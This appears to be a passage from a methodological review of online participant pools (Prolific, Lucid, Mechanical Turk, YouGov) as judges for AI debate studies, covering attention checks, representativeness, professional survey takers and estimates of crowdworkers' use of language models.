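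Phones cannot explain the whole difference, however. Forthright had about the same share of phone users as Lucid but ranked a tier higher, while direct Mechanical Turk had hardly any and still came near the bottom. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* included Pollfish, which reaches people through their phones. Its participants passed an average of 2.52 of three attention checks, compared with 2.79 on Prolific, 2.36 on Qualtrics and 2.28 on Mechanical Turk. Participants in all these comparisons chose their own device, so using a phone may be more a sign that someone is answering in a spare moment than a cause of careless answers.

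The device could matter more for a debate than for a short questionnaire, because a judge on a small screen has to scroll back to compare what the two sides wrote. Requiring a computer would solve that problem, but on Lucid or Forthright it would exclude roughly seven participants in ten, including everybody who has no computer. The sample would probably lose much of the representativeness that made it attractive.

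Stagnaro and colleagues also repeated two well-known experiments. In one, Americans are less supportive of spending when a question calls it "welfare" than when it mentions helping the poor. This average effect appeared in all nine samples. Differences in the effect by party, race and age appeared only in the more representative samples, and weighting the others did not reveal them. A Prolific study might therefore correctly show that debate changes judges' minds on average, but fail to detect the difference if it changed conservatives' minds more than liberals'.

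### Attention on Prolific and elsewhere

Prolific also ranked at or near the top in older comparisons. Peer and colleagues recruited about 500 Americans from each of five sources in September 2020, without screening for past performance. They measured comprehension by asking participants to restate two sets of instructions in their own words. One set told people to count the faces in a picture and then, in a further paragraph, to ignore this and report zero.

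*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared participants from four paid sources and a pool of psychology students. Participants counted as high-quality if they failed no more than one of five attention checks and met several other conditions, such as taking at least three minutes and not sharing a location with another participant. They also watched one of three videos, each about 75 seconds long, and later had to pick out its description.

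| Sample | Passed both attention checks (2021 study) | Understood both sets of instructions (2021 study) | High-quality participants (2023 study) | Recognised the video (2023 study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 69% | 81% | 68% | 83% |
| CloudResearch Toolkit | 47% | 45% | 62% | 82% |
| Mechanical Turk | 46% | 42% | 26% | 52% |
| Qualtrics | 23% | 52% | 53% | 75% |
| Dynata | 22% | 51% | – | – |
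| Students | – | – | 53% | 73% |

Three of the five people who wrote the 2021 study worked for Prolific. According to Douglas and colleagues, CloudResearch's staff objected to an earlier version because it was run with many of the company's quality filters off. Peer and colleagues then added a comparison from March 2021 with the filters on, and the overall scores of Prolific and CloudResearch no longer differed significantly. Douglas and colleagues had no funding from any platform and still ranked Prolific first, so Prolific's good record does not depend on research by its own employees.

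Prolific makes researchers choose between a sample that matches the census and one filtered by approval rate. In that second comparison, Prolific's participants did about as well without a minimum approval rate as with one. Half or more of the participants on each platform in the 2020 survey reported approval rates of 98% or above, so the filter does little to distinguish between them. A researcher who chooses the representative sample therefore probably loses little by giving up the filter.

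Honesty was a weaker point. At the end of the 2021 survey, participants heard about a better-paid study for people of their own sex who were several years older than their reported age. On Prolific, 48% falsely claimed to qualify, compared with 55% on CloudResearch and 60% on Mechanical Turk. Quotas rely on self-reported demographics, so a false claim could put someone in the wrong group. Stagnaro and colleagues found a hint of this in their less representative samples, which lacked some familiar patterns, such as stronger support for Trump among men.

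Pass rates depend heavily on how hard the attention checks are, so they can be used to rank platforms within one study but are hard to compare across studies. Only 69% of Prolific's participants passed both checks in 2020, but 98% chose "strongly agree" when Douglas and colleagues told them to. To pass one of the 2020 checks, participants had to choose "strongly disagree", not just "disagree", in response to the statement "I currently don't pay attention to the questions I'm being asked in the survey". *Polling Across Borders* reports similar and generally high pass rates for Lucid and its competitor Morning Consult in six countries, although Lucid came near the bottom in the nine-sample comparison.

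The table has no figures for people recruited at random. *Response Quality in Nonprobability and Probability-based Online Panels* (Cornesse and Blom, 2020) compared answers to the same questionnaire from seven opt-in panels and three probability panels, which recruit at random, in Germany during the same period. Members of the opt-in panels straight-lined more (gave the same answer to a series of questions), a sign of answering with little effort. They were no more likely to skip questions, and changing how the midpoint of an answer scale was displayed had no significant effect on either kind of panel.

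American evidence suggests that a small minority accounts for much of the difference. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) drew on more than 60,000 interviews from six sources. Pew Research Center classified 7% of participants on a crowdsourcing platform as bogus, along with 5% in opt-in panels and 1% in panels recruited by post from random addresses. (Bogus respondents here are people whose answers show little or no effort to respond truthfully.)

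Pew Research Center also asked everyone how closely they had followed news of a revised Chinese criminal procedure law, which American news outlets had barely mentioned. Between 15% and 19% of the opt-in participants claimed to have followed it very or fairly closely, about twice the 8% in the address-recruited panels. In another test, Pew asked people how many hours they spent online and told half of them to leave out email. The instruction should lower the average answer if people read it, and it lowered the average by similar amounts in both kinds of sample. Most opt-in participants therefore seem to read a short question about as carefully as people recruited at random.

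### When quotas match and answers do not

Researchers use quota-matched panels mainly in the hope that people who match the population demographically will also answer like it. Kennedy, Mercer and colleagues tested this for Pew in 2016. They bought nine opt-in samples from eight suppliers, gave each the same 56 questions and compared the answers to 20 of them with government benchmarks. They also included Pew's own probability panel.

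Demographic match was a poor guide to accuracy. The two least accurate samples, A and D, ranked third and second for matching the population on gender, age, race, ethnicity and education. They had people from the right groups, but those people did not represent their groups well. Across the nine samples, estimates were off by an average of 11.3 points for black Americans and 15.1 points for Hispanic Americans. Every sample also contained too many people active in their communities. On average, the samples overstated the share of adults who had volunteered through a group in the past year by 23 points, according to Pew Research Center.

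In 2016, Pew's probability panel had the smallest average error of the samples compared on questions unrelated to civic life, at 4.1 points, but tied for the largest on civic questions, at 13.4. Pew had recruited its members through a 20-minute telephone interview about politics, which people with no interest in politics would be the most likely to refuse. The panel therefore had the same self-selection problem as citizens' assemblies, even though its members were invited at random.

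Sample I was the most accurate, and its supplier had balanced it on political ideology, political interest and internet use as well as demographics. Kennedy and colleagues thought this balancing explained most of the sample's success but could not test the idea with a single survey. The German nutrition assembly similarly balanced its members on diet.

Random recruitment had a clearer advantage in Pew's 2023 comparison. By then Pew was recruiting by post, and it compared three probability panels with three opt-in samples, with about 5,000 people in each. The opt-in samples all filled demographic quotas, and Pew weighted all six samples the same way. Across 28 benchmarks, the average error was 5.8 points in the opt-in samples and 2.6 points in the probability panels. For adults under 30, on a slightly shorter list of benchmarks, the average errors were 11.2 and 3.6 points. The probability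 panels did worse on one question, overstating turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, while two of the opt-in samples came within one point.

Pew traced much of the opt-in error to people who usually answer "yes". In the opt-in samples, 8% of all adults, 15% of adults under 30 and 19% of Hispanic adults said yes to at least ten of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 to 2% of each group in the probability panels. Such respondents can make a rare opinion look common. In December 2023, a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, a polling firm, reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) called the poll "almost certainly wrong" and cited Pew's work on bogus respondents.

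Judges who habitually answer yes could decide a close debate. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a city should adopt some policy, and the judges who read the arguments split 48 to 52 against it. If the other 8% of the panel answers yes to everything, the policy wins by about 52 to 48. A researcher can reduce this bias by reversing the wording of the question for half of the judges. The yes-sayers' votes then split evenly, and the policy loses by about 48 to 52, as it did among the judges who read the arguments.

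Repeating the survey would not expose this kind of error, because a panel that recruits the same kinds of people each time will keep giving the same answers, whether or not they match the public's. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the consistency of online opt-in polls* (2021) describes three identical surveys that Pew bought from one supplier in consecutive months. Only two of 95 measures changed significantly.

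The ranking of options was more dependable than the exact percentages. In 2016 Pew asked all ten samples about 11 hobbies and interests and compared the popularity of every pair of answers, including "none of the above". The samples all agreed on which answer was more popular in 48 of 66 pairs, and most of the disagreements involved answers within a few points of each other. A debate verdict is also a choice between two options, so an opt-in panel is more likely to name the right winner when the public leans heavily to one side than when it is closely divided, though hobbies are an easier subject than contested values.

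A researcher who wants random recruitment without organising a lottery could hire a probability panel, whose members join after a random invitation and then answer surveys repeatedly. They could judge debates at home, much as Prolific's participants do. Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar note that many official and academic surveys already use such panels (*Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*, 2026).

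### Prolific and attitudes to AI

General surveys may miss differences that matter when the debate is about AI itself. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) asked two American samples the same questions about AI in November and December 2024. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, published the results. Prolific supplied 1,510 people through its representative option, and the polling company Ipsos supplied 1,099, matched to the census on age, sex, region, race and ethnicity, education and income.

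The Prolific sample matched the census closely on age and sex, but only 8% of it was Hispanic, compared with 19% of the population. About half of the Prolific participants had a bachelor's degree or more, compared with 39% of the Ipsos sample, and fewer than 1% had not finished high school, compared with 10%. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), Prolific participants averaged 2.83 and Ipsos participants 3.14. Prolific participants were also less religious, with 36% saying they were atheist, agnostic or of no religion, compared with 22% of the Ipsos sample.

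Experience of AI differed even more. In the Prolific sample, 64% had held a conversation with an AI or robot, compared with 29% in the Ipsos sample. Almost half of the Ipsos participants and 16% of the Prolific participants had none of the experiences on the list, which also included reading about AI ethics and talking about AI with friends or family.

The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items, even after weighting. Pauketat and colleagues combined many of the items into six indices. The standardised gaps below are approximate, calculated from their regression statistics and the sample sizes.

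| Index | Ipsos mean | Prolific mean | Gap in standard deviations | Share of gap explained by measured traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AIs have minds | 45.61 | 40.62 | 0.22 | −44% |
| Moral concern for AI | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.45 | 4% |
| Support for treating sentient AI well | 3.98 | 3.79 | 0.14 | −120% |
| Caution about developing sentient AI | 4.82 | 4.51 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Activism on behalf of sentient AI | 3.81 | 3.58 | 0.16 | −111% |
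| Perceived threat from AI | 4.72 | 4.47 | 0.17 | −40% |

The last column uses Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to estimate how much of the gap would disappear if the two samples were matched on age, sex, income, politics and experience of AI. For moral concern, these traits explain about 0.02 of the 0.43-point gap. A negative share means that the traits predict a gap in the opposite direction. On perceived threat, Prolific's participants would be expected to score about 0.10 points higher than the Ipsos sample. They scored 0.25 points lower, which leaves 0.35 points that the measured traits don't explain.

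Screening out people who use AI a lot, or giving them less weight, could not fix this difference. People with more exposure to AI tended to have more moral concern, so a Prolific sample with ordinary exposure would probably have been even further from the Ipsos result. Something else about the people who join Prolific, or about how the two samples answered, must explain the difference.

The Ipsos sample scored higher than the Prolific sample on all six indices, although someone who sees AI as a threat need not also want to campaign on its behalf. One possible explanation is that some Ipsos participants agreed with whatever they read, which would raise many of the scores together. Ipsos used online panels, including Dynata's, where only 22% of participants had passed both of Peer and colleagues' attention checks. Pauketat and colleagues had no external benchmark for attitudes to AI, so their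 results show that the two opt-in samples disagree but not which is closer to the public. The Ipsos sample is more like the country in education and religion, but Prolific's participants may have read the questions more carefully.

For debates about AI, either explanation is a problem. In the Prolific sample 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, against 66% in the Ipsos sample. Both samples favour the ban, but a nine-point gap would reverse the result on any question where the public splits 54 to 46. Familiarity with chatbots could also affect how judges weigh the debate. Someone who uses them every day may be quicker to notice a confidently stated mistake, or more willing to trust fluent prose, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger in a census-matched panel.

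### Removing inattentive participants

Researchers usually deal with inattention by excluding people who fail attention checks. Stagnaro and colleagues found that two simple checks at the start of the survey raised average response validity from 0.771 to 0.822, with the largest gains in the worst samples. Filtering on one or two checks did not noticeably reduce representativeness, but stricter filters harmed it more, especially on Lucid.

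Another reason attention checks work best at the start is that excluding people after they have judged a debate or a consultancy may make the two groups less comparable. A debate is longer and more tiring than a single adviser's case, so more of its judges might fail a late check, and those who remained would be unusually patient. An entry check avoids this by removing people before anyone knows which condition they will face.

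According to many earlier studies, excluding participants who fail attention checks can skew a sample. Blatte and Schaffner (2026), in *Surviving the screens*, review evidence that young, black, male and less educated participants fail these checks more often. They also cite a survey on climate change by Juan and Revilla (2021), in which the nearly 58% of participants who failed a check differed from the rest on five attitudes.

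Excluding people who fail attention checks makes a panel less representative when more people fail. Suppose 60% of a panel has no degree. If 20% of them and 10% of the graduates fail an easy check, the share without a degree falls only to 57% among those who remain. If 70% and 40% fail a harder check (58% of the whole panel), the share falls to 43%. This may be why Stagnaro and colleagues saw little damage from two simple checks while other researchers have reported serious skews.

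Quotas can hide the loss without correcting it. If the platform screens people with attention checks at the start and keeps recruiting until each group is full, the final panel has the right number of young men, but all of them passed the checks. They may follow politics more closely than the young men the platform turned away.

Exclusion also removes people who were paying attention. On Qualtrics, 52% of Peer and colleagues' participants understood both sets of instructions but only 23% passed both checks, so at least 29% of the sample understood the instructions and failed at least one check. On Prolific, the minimum was 12%.

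Some inattentive people pass a survey company's quality checks. Blatte and Schaffner studied responses to the Cooperative Election Study, a large American academic survey run by YouGov, that remained after YouGov had removed people who answered too fast, gave the same answer to a whole series of questions, skipped too many questions or wrote nonsense. They looked for participants who supported two incompatible policies, such as always allowing abortion and making it illegal in all circumstances. About 2% contradicted themselves on both abortion and policing, and another 7 to 8% did so on only one.

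The true number of inattentive participants is probably higher, since someone who clicks at random will often avoid a contradiction by luck. Blatte and Schaffner estimate that their method catches between 44% and 75% of the inattentive people left in the survey. If so, between 12% and 23% of the participants who passed YouGov's screening read carelessly at least some of the time.

Those who contradicted themselves were younger, less educated and less interested in politics. Such people are underrepresented in surveys, so the weighting gave them more influence. In 2020, participants who contradicted themselves twice had an average weight of 1.38, compared with 0.98 for those who never did. Weighting a crowdworker panel to match the public may therefore give the most influence to the people who pay the least attention.

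Removing the contradictory participants hardly changed the overall vote estimates, but it changed results for small groups. Of 839 participants who identified as transgender in 2022, 240 had contradicted themselves, and some of them had probably ticked the box by mistake. Removing those 240 increased Biden's lead over Trump in this group from 59 to 69 points. A debate panel of a few hundred people could give a reasonable overall verdict and still misrepresent how a minority voted.

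Researchers would not have to exclude inattentive participants if they could get them to pay attention. Blatte and Schaffner tried this by asking some participants who had supported both more and less policing whether they had meant to. About half said they had. A few pages later in the survey, 33% of those who saw this prompt contradicted themselves on abortion, compared with 35% of those who did not see it. Those who saw the prompt also read no more slowly than the others.

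### What a passed check leaves open

An attention check covers a sentence or a paragraph, while a debate judge may have to read several hundred words and remember which side said what. The video test is closer to that task. Participants chose from three descriptions, so those who had not watched would still be right a third of the time by guessing. If everyone who did not know guessed, the 83% success rate on Prolific means that about 75% knew which video they had seen. About a quarter may therefore have missed the main subject of a 75-second video, although nearly all of the sample had followed the simple instruction to choose "strongly agree". On Mechanical Turk, the same calculation suggests that over 70% may have missed it.

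Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Survey Data Quality*, compared online platforms with university laboratory pools each year from 2021 to 2024, aiming for about 200 people per pool. Online participants did better on attention checks, but laboratory participants did better on "accuracy checks", which included reading comprehension. Correlations between quality measures were often below 0.17, so one measure often explained less than 3% of the variation in another. Crowdworkers may have become good at spotting checks without reading everything else as well.

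Bogus respondents often pass attention checks too. Pew Research Center found in 2020 that the two most common screens, for speed and for attention, missed most of them. Blatte and Schaffner report that 84% of the bogus respondents in Pew's study passed the attention check. AI programs can now pass such checks as well.

Reading time is not a reliable measure of attention. Rettig and Blom (2024) studied how the length of an experimental text affected whether members of a probability panel read it, and compared this with how long they spent on it. They concluded that a time limit would wrongly label fast readers as inattentive. In a debate with 600 words of argument, a two-minute cut-off would exclude anyone who reads faster than 300 words a minute, and keep anyone who left the page open that long without reading it.

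Mock vignettes come closer to testing what a judge does. Before the experiment, participants read a short passage on another subject and answer factual questions about it. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* reports that people who did well on these questions responded more strongly to the experimental material. Scores had little relation to politics or demographic traits, so using them should distort a panel less than older checks do. Researchers can also keep everyone in the sample and estimate how the result varies with the score, instead of choosing a pass mark.

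A debate experiment could use a short practice debate in this way, asking judges which side made which claim. This would identify judges who can follow a debate of that length. A judge could still answer every question correctly and then vote for the more confident debater without weighing the arguments. On a question of value, researchers could not detect this by comparing the vote with a correct verdict, because there isn't one.

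## Browsing records and self-reports: how professional survey takers differ

Results from a debate panel made up largely of professional survey takers could mislead researchers if the panelists rush through the arguments, hold unusual opinions, or have learned how experiments work and answer accordingly. The evidence is much stronger for some of these problems than for others.

### Counting the surveys people take

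Researchers disagree on how many surveys make someone a professional. Hillygus, Jackson and Young (2014), in *Professional respondents in non-probability online panels*, found thresholds in earlier work that ranged from four surveys a month to 30. Other researchers count how many panels a person belongs to, or how long the person has been a member. The label covers both people who join panels for the money and take every survey they can find, and people who become practised by staying in one panel for years.

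Most estimates of how often people take surveys rely on self-reports. Hillygus and colleagues questioned 1,000 American adults from YouGov's opt-in panel during the 2010 congressional election. On average, participants reported taking 4.5 surveys in the past four weeks, and 53% said they belonged to more than one panel. Such figures are probably too low, because some panel companies discourage frequent survey taking, participants may guess that researchers disapprove of it, and few people could remember the exact number. Hillygus and colleagues suspected that "none" was the least honest answer. When they excluded everyone who gave it, nearly all the differences between frequent and infrequent survey takers became clearer.

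A survey company's records don't depend on its members' memory or honesty. Sandorf, Persson and Broberg, in *Using an Integrated Choice and Latent Variable Model*, identified professional survey takers from data on how long people had been in a panel, how often they responded and how many surveys they finished. But one company's records would miss the surveys its members take elsewhere. Web browsing records cover every site a person visits on a tracked device. Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Who's cheating on your survey?*, used them to show that some participants in Germany and the United States cheated on tests of political knowledge.

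### What the browsing records show

*Survey Professionalism* (Clemm von Hohenberg, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to survey taking. It combined survey answers with more than 96 million web visits by 3,886 Americans recruited in 2018 and 2019 through Facebook advertisements, YouGov and Lucid.

Facebook and Lucid participants uploaded up to 90 days of history from their desktop browsers. YouGov's participants had installed a tracking tool, which recorded about two months of activity on computers and phones. Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues identified survey sites by taking the addresses of questionnaire software from a published list, adding any site with "survey" in its host name, and having two assistants classify the 500 most visited sites in each sample. Signing up for a panel, choosing a survey and collecting the reward all counted as survey visits, so the number of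 visits is not the number of completed surveys.

Under the main definition, a professional averaged more than 100 survey visits per day they were online. A second definition required surveys to make up more than half of a person's visits, and a third required them to take up more than half of the person's browsing time. A looser definition included anyone who met at least one of these three thresholds.

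| | Facebook | YouGov | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 707 | 957 | 2,222 |
| Survey sites' share of all web visits | 10.2% | 23.9% | 54.6% |
| Survey sites' share of browsing time | 8.7% | 18.2% | 43.0% |
| Professionals, depending on the threshold | 1.7–10.9% | 7.6–11.6% | 34.7–66.2% |
| Professionals by at least one threshold | 11.9% | 16.6% | 71.4% |
| Tried to take at least one questionnaire again | 26.7% | 15.3% | 71.5% |

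The Lucid participants visited survey sites about nine times as often as Google. Lucid was also one of the two suppliers whose samples came closest to the American public in the nine-sample comparison, so a panel can resemble the population fairly well even if most of its members spend hours taking surveys.

These shares could be too high, because someone who takes surveys for money may also be more willing to sell a browsing history. Only about 30% of the Facebook recruits and 16% of the Lucid recruits shared theirs. Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues weighted those who shared to resemble all recruits, but weighting on age or education cannot correct for an interest in money. When they recalculated their lowest estimates assuming that professionals were more common among those who shared, the estimates fell to about 1% for Facebook, 5% for YouGov and 20% for Lucid. The desktop histories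 also missed anything people did on their phones, and most Lucid participants in the later nine-sample comparison used phones. The study did not include Prolific, and the shares in its three samples differ too much to support a guess about Prolific's.

### Speed without much carelessness

The median professional took 6.9% less time than the median non-professional on Lucid, 13.4% less on Facebook and 18.7% less on YouGov. On Lucid, the difference was less than a minute and a half on a survey of about 20 minutes. Faster completion could reflect experience as well as inattention, since someone who has seen hundreds of questionnaires will find the format easier to follow.

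Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues had a better test, because all three samples answered many of the same questions again in a later wave. People who click without reading should give less consistent answers the second time. Across some 240 questions, professionals were no less consistent than other respondents. They were slightly more likely to give the same answer to every question in a series, but the difference was significant only in the YouGov sample and disappeared under the other definitions of a professional. The consistency test can't detect people who agree with everything, since their answers are also consistent, and it used short questions instead of long arguments.

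Earlier studies based on self-reports reached much the same conclusion. Matthijsse, De Leeuw and Hox (2015), in *Internet panels, professional respondents, and data quality*, analysed 19 Dutch panels that together covered 90% of the people answering online market research in the Netherlands. They used latent class analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers, and found four types that ranged from professional to altruistic. The professionals did not seem to threaten data quality much. Zhang, Antoun and colleagues (2019), in *Professional Respondents in Opt-in Online Panels*, divided American panel members into professionals, average members and novices, using four surveys from 2008 to 2011 with about 2,400 participants each. The professionals were the most likely to say they had joined for money, but the novices were the most likely to give low-quality answers. In both studies,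 professionals sped through surveys more often but did not straight-line more often, which matches most of the browsing results.

The self-report studies could have missed carelessness among professionals. A professional who claimed to have taken few surveys would count as a novice, and if careless people were also more likely to lie about this, their poor answers would make novices look worse and professionals better. Identifying professionals from browsing records removes this problem, and they still do not look much more careless than other panel members.

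Experienced participants may even be preferable. In the 2010 election survey, frequent survey takers reported more effort and spent slightly longer on the questionnaire. Hillygus and colleagues estimated that someone who had taken one survey in the past month had a 15% chance of dropping out before the second wave, compared with less than 1% for someone who had taken 30. The busiest workers on Mechanical Turk were also more likely to say they were working alone, without the television on or a chat window open. People who depend on the income have a reason to follow instructions, because a platform can withhold payment or future work.

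Frequent survey takers in the 2010 survey, however, skipped more questions, said "don't know" more often and typed more nonsense or empty replies into text boxes. But they also knew less about politics, and once Hillygus and colleagues accounted for this, five of the six relationships were no longer significant. Many of them may have read the questions but not known what to say. Other experienced survey takers may look more diligent only because careless newcomers get bored and leave, or lose access after failing too many checks.

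### Whose opinions they hold

How much professionals change a panel's verdict depends on their share of the panel and on how far their opinions differ from everyone else's. If their support for an answer is 10 points higher than other members', they raise the panel's overall support by 3.5 points when they make up 35% of the panel and by 0.2 points when they make up 2%.

In the 2010 election survey, those who had taken at least five surveys in the past four weeks differed from the rest in ways that could affect a political debate:

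| | Five or more surveys | Fewer than five |
|---|---|---|
| Answered all four political knowledge questions correctly | 31% | 51% |
| Interested in politics most of the time | 53% | 70% |
| Said they had voted | 76% | 95% |
| Called themselves moderate | 30% | 20% |

Frequent and infrequent survey takers both reported higher turnout than the 45.5% an official survey found among eligible citizens, but the frequent survey takers were closer to that figure. Hillygus and colleagues suspected that infrequent survey takers had joined this survey because politics interested them, while frequent survey takers had joined for the payment and did not much care about the topic. If so, removing the frequent survey takers would have made the sample less representative. Citizens' assemblies tend to miss people with little interest in politics, and paying people for small tasks may be one way to reach some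 of them.

Professionals in the later YouGov sample again knew less about politics and followed it less, but those in the Lucid sample were more interested in politics than other members. Under every definition of professionals that Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues used, Lucid's professionals were older and more conservative, while YouGov's had warmer feelings towards people in the opposing party. No difference appeared consistently in all three samples, so researchers cannot apply one general correction for professionals and would have to measure them on the panel they use.

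Surveys of demographics and party loyalty can also miss differences that affect how people judge. Valentino, Zhirkov and colleagues (2020), in *The consequences of personality biases in online panels for measuring public opinion*, found that panel members who had completed more surveys scored lower on openness, a personality trait associated with curiosity about new ideas. They warned that relying on such people could bias many estimates. If less open people are also slower to change their minds, which is a guess, debate would seem less persuasive when tested on frequent survey takers than it would be for the public.

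Nearly all these comparisons are between professionals and other members of the same panel. Both groups volunteered, so they can resemble each other and still differ from people who would never join. A small gap between them therefore does not show that either group is representative.

### What practice does to an experiment

The clearest evidence of harm comes from people who have done the same task before. Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, had people complete 12 well-known psychology tasks twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. The Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant* reports that the average difference between experimental conditions fell from 0.82 standard deviations the first time to 0.63 the second. A researcher would need about 70% more participants to detect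 the smaller effect equally well.

The decline was steepest among people who saw a different condition the second time. Seeing both versions of the question may have helped them work out what the experiment was about, but Chandler and colleagues had no direct evidence of the cause. Effects could shrink even when participants did not remember the earlier study, so asking people whether they have seen a task before is a poor safeguard. Chandler and colleagues, quoted in *Brain power* (Boyes, 2016), call such answers "an imperfect measure of prior participation" and say these answers fail to identify even some of the people whose behaviour changed most.

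Practice can also make people look more thoughtful than they are. The cognitive reflection test asks, for example, how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is five. Among 100 Mechanical Turk workers, those who had completed more studies did better on the original questions, which were common on the platform, but no better on new questions with the same structure. The experienced workers had apparently learned the answers, or at least to expect a trick. Workers also warned one another about attention checks on discussion boards, so a high pass rate on a familiar check may partly measure experience.

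Some results hold up when participants repeat an experiment. Nine standard effects from research on perception, memory and language were just as large when Mechanical Turk workers repeated the experiments three or four days later, whether the words and pictures were the same or new. These experiments measured things like reaction times and false memories, which participants cannot change much by knowing the experiment's purpose. A judge choosing between two arguments has more control over the response. General experience also seems to matter less than exposure to the particular material. Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues report that two experimental treatments had similar effects on professionals and non-professionals in the Lucid sample.

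Repeat attempts at the same questionnaire are therefore a particular concern. Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues looked for people who returned to a questionnaire's web address at least an hour later, after visiting another site or page in between. When professionals were defined as people who spent over half their browsing time on survey sites, 85% of professionals on Lucid had done this at least once, compared with 45% of non-professionals. On YouGov the figures were 69% and 8%. Professionals open more questionnaires and so have more chances to repeat one, but they also repeated a larger share of those they opened. The records don't show whether repeat attempts succeeded, since a questionnaire may have turned the person away. The average share repeated was also low, at 2 to 7% in the three samples. Lucid recruits participants from many other panels, so one person can receive the same invitation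 through two of them. In a debate experiment, that person could submit two verdicts, or judge a debate after already reading the same arguments from a single adviser.

Much of this evidence comes from Mechanical Turk. According to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*, Amazon planned to close the platform on September 30, 2026. Its former workers may move to other platforms, where researchers would have no record of the studies they had already done.

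### Judging once and judging often

None of these studies involved debate judges, so applying their findings to debate requires inference. A citizen drawn by lot normally serves once, while a crowdworker can keep accepting debates as long as researchers post them. A small share of workers also tends to do much of the work on a platform. Across 132 academic studies on Mechanical Turk, the busiest 10% of workers submitted 41% of the responses. If 500 people produced 1,000 debate verdicts in the same proportions, 50 of them would supply 410 verdicts, or about eight each.

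Experienced judges might become better at noticing when one side of a debate avoids a question. On factual topics, judges who learn the correct answer afterwards could also pick up shortcuts, such as trusting the side that quotes more often, which would fail once the debaters changed tactics. Researchers could detect that failure, but on questions of value, experienced judges might diverge from the public's judgment without anyone noticing. Familiarity with a subject could also cause them to diverge. The busiest Mechanical Turk workers were the most likely to remember taking part in common experiments, including trolley problems, which are moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. These workers may have already made up their minds before they judge a debate about such a dilemma.

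Selection by lot does not by itself prevent judges from becoming practised. An assembly that spent several days judging debates would give its members more practice than most crowdworkers get. A fresh panel for every batch would solve the problem, but organisers would have to pay for new invitations each time. On a platform, a researcher can allow each person one verdict and exclude anyone who took part in the same team's earlier studies. Prolific also limits access to studies to spread them more evenly and restrict the number of professional survey takers, though it says a stricter limit slows data collection. These measures do not reveal whether someone has judged debates for another research group.

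An experiment could separate the effect of practice from differences in who seeks it out. Researchers would recruit people who had never judged a debate, randomly assign half to judge 20 debates and the rest to spend the same time on unrelated tasks, and then show everyone the same new debate. Any difference between the two groups' verdicts larger than chance would come from practice, because both groups would have joined for the same reasons.

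## Keystrokes, classifiers and confessions: how often crowdworkers use language models

Unlike a practised survey taker, a participant who pastes a debate into ChatGPT and submits its reply may not be supplying a person's judgment. An LLM-assisted answer is one that a real participant submitted but a large language model (LLM) wrote or shaped. Prolific considers such answers more common than AI programs that complete whole surveys on their own. Researchers estimate how common they are by analysing the text, recording what participants type and paste, or asking them. Each method misses some LLM use and mistakes some innocent behaviour for it, and the estimates range from 0% to 84%.

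### Text classifiers

The first estimate comes from Mechanical Turk in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers a dollar to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words, a laborious task that a chatbot can do easily. An experiment from before ChatGPT had used the same abstracts, so they had 128 summaries that people must have written themselves. They generated 320 more with ChatGPT and trained a small language model to tell the two kinds apart. It classified 99% of test summaries correctly, whereas GPTZero, a commercial tool, detected only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

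They then ran this classifier, which estimates the probability that an LLM wrote a text, on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It gave 21 summaries (46%) a probability above 50%, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%. The headline range of 33–46% therefore comes from the choice of cut-off. Sampling error is larger, as the 95% confidence intervals around the two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

Some weeks later, a larger team repeated the task on Prolific (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*). They collected summaries from 161 workers and estimated, by three methods, that 33–35% had used an LLM. In a second experiment with 720 workers, they estimated that 27.6% of those who faced no restrictions had used one. Denison (2023), in *LLM use in research*, an article for Prolific, rounds these results to 30% and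 cautions that the task made AI look attractive and was not typical of the platform. Prolific has a commercial reason to stress this, but Veselovsky and colleagues also say they chose the task because it is easy for LLMs.

Most surveys have no earlier set of human answers to train a classifier on. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, instead asked general-purpose models whether answers to seven surveys were AI-generated. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any answer flagged in them was presumably a false alarm. GPT-4 flagged 42% of the answers in those four surveys.

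The false-alarm rate can be used to correct the later figures. If a detector catches all LLM-assisted answers and wrongly flags a share a of the human ones, the share it flags in total is f + (1 − f) × a, where f is the true share of assisted answers. Solving for f gives:

f = (share flagged − a) ÷ (1 − a)

| Model used as detector | Flagged in 2021 surveys | Flagged in 2023–24 surveys | Corrected share |
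|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 6% | 31% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 54% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 56% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 10% | 39% | 32% |

The raw figures for the later surveys range from 31% to 56%, and the corrected ones from 20% to 32%. The corrected figures are rough, since the later surveys covered other subjects and a detector that misses some LLM text would make them too low. Two of the three later surveys also used Mechanical Turk. The third used Prolific, and GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged 18% of its answers, or 13% after the same correction.

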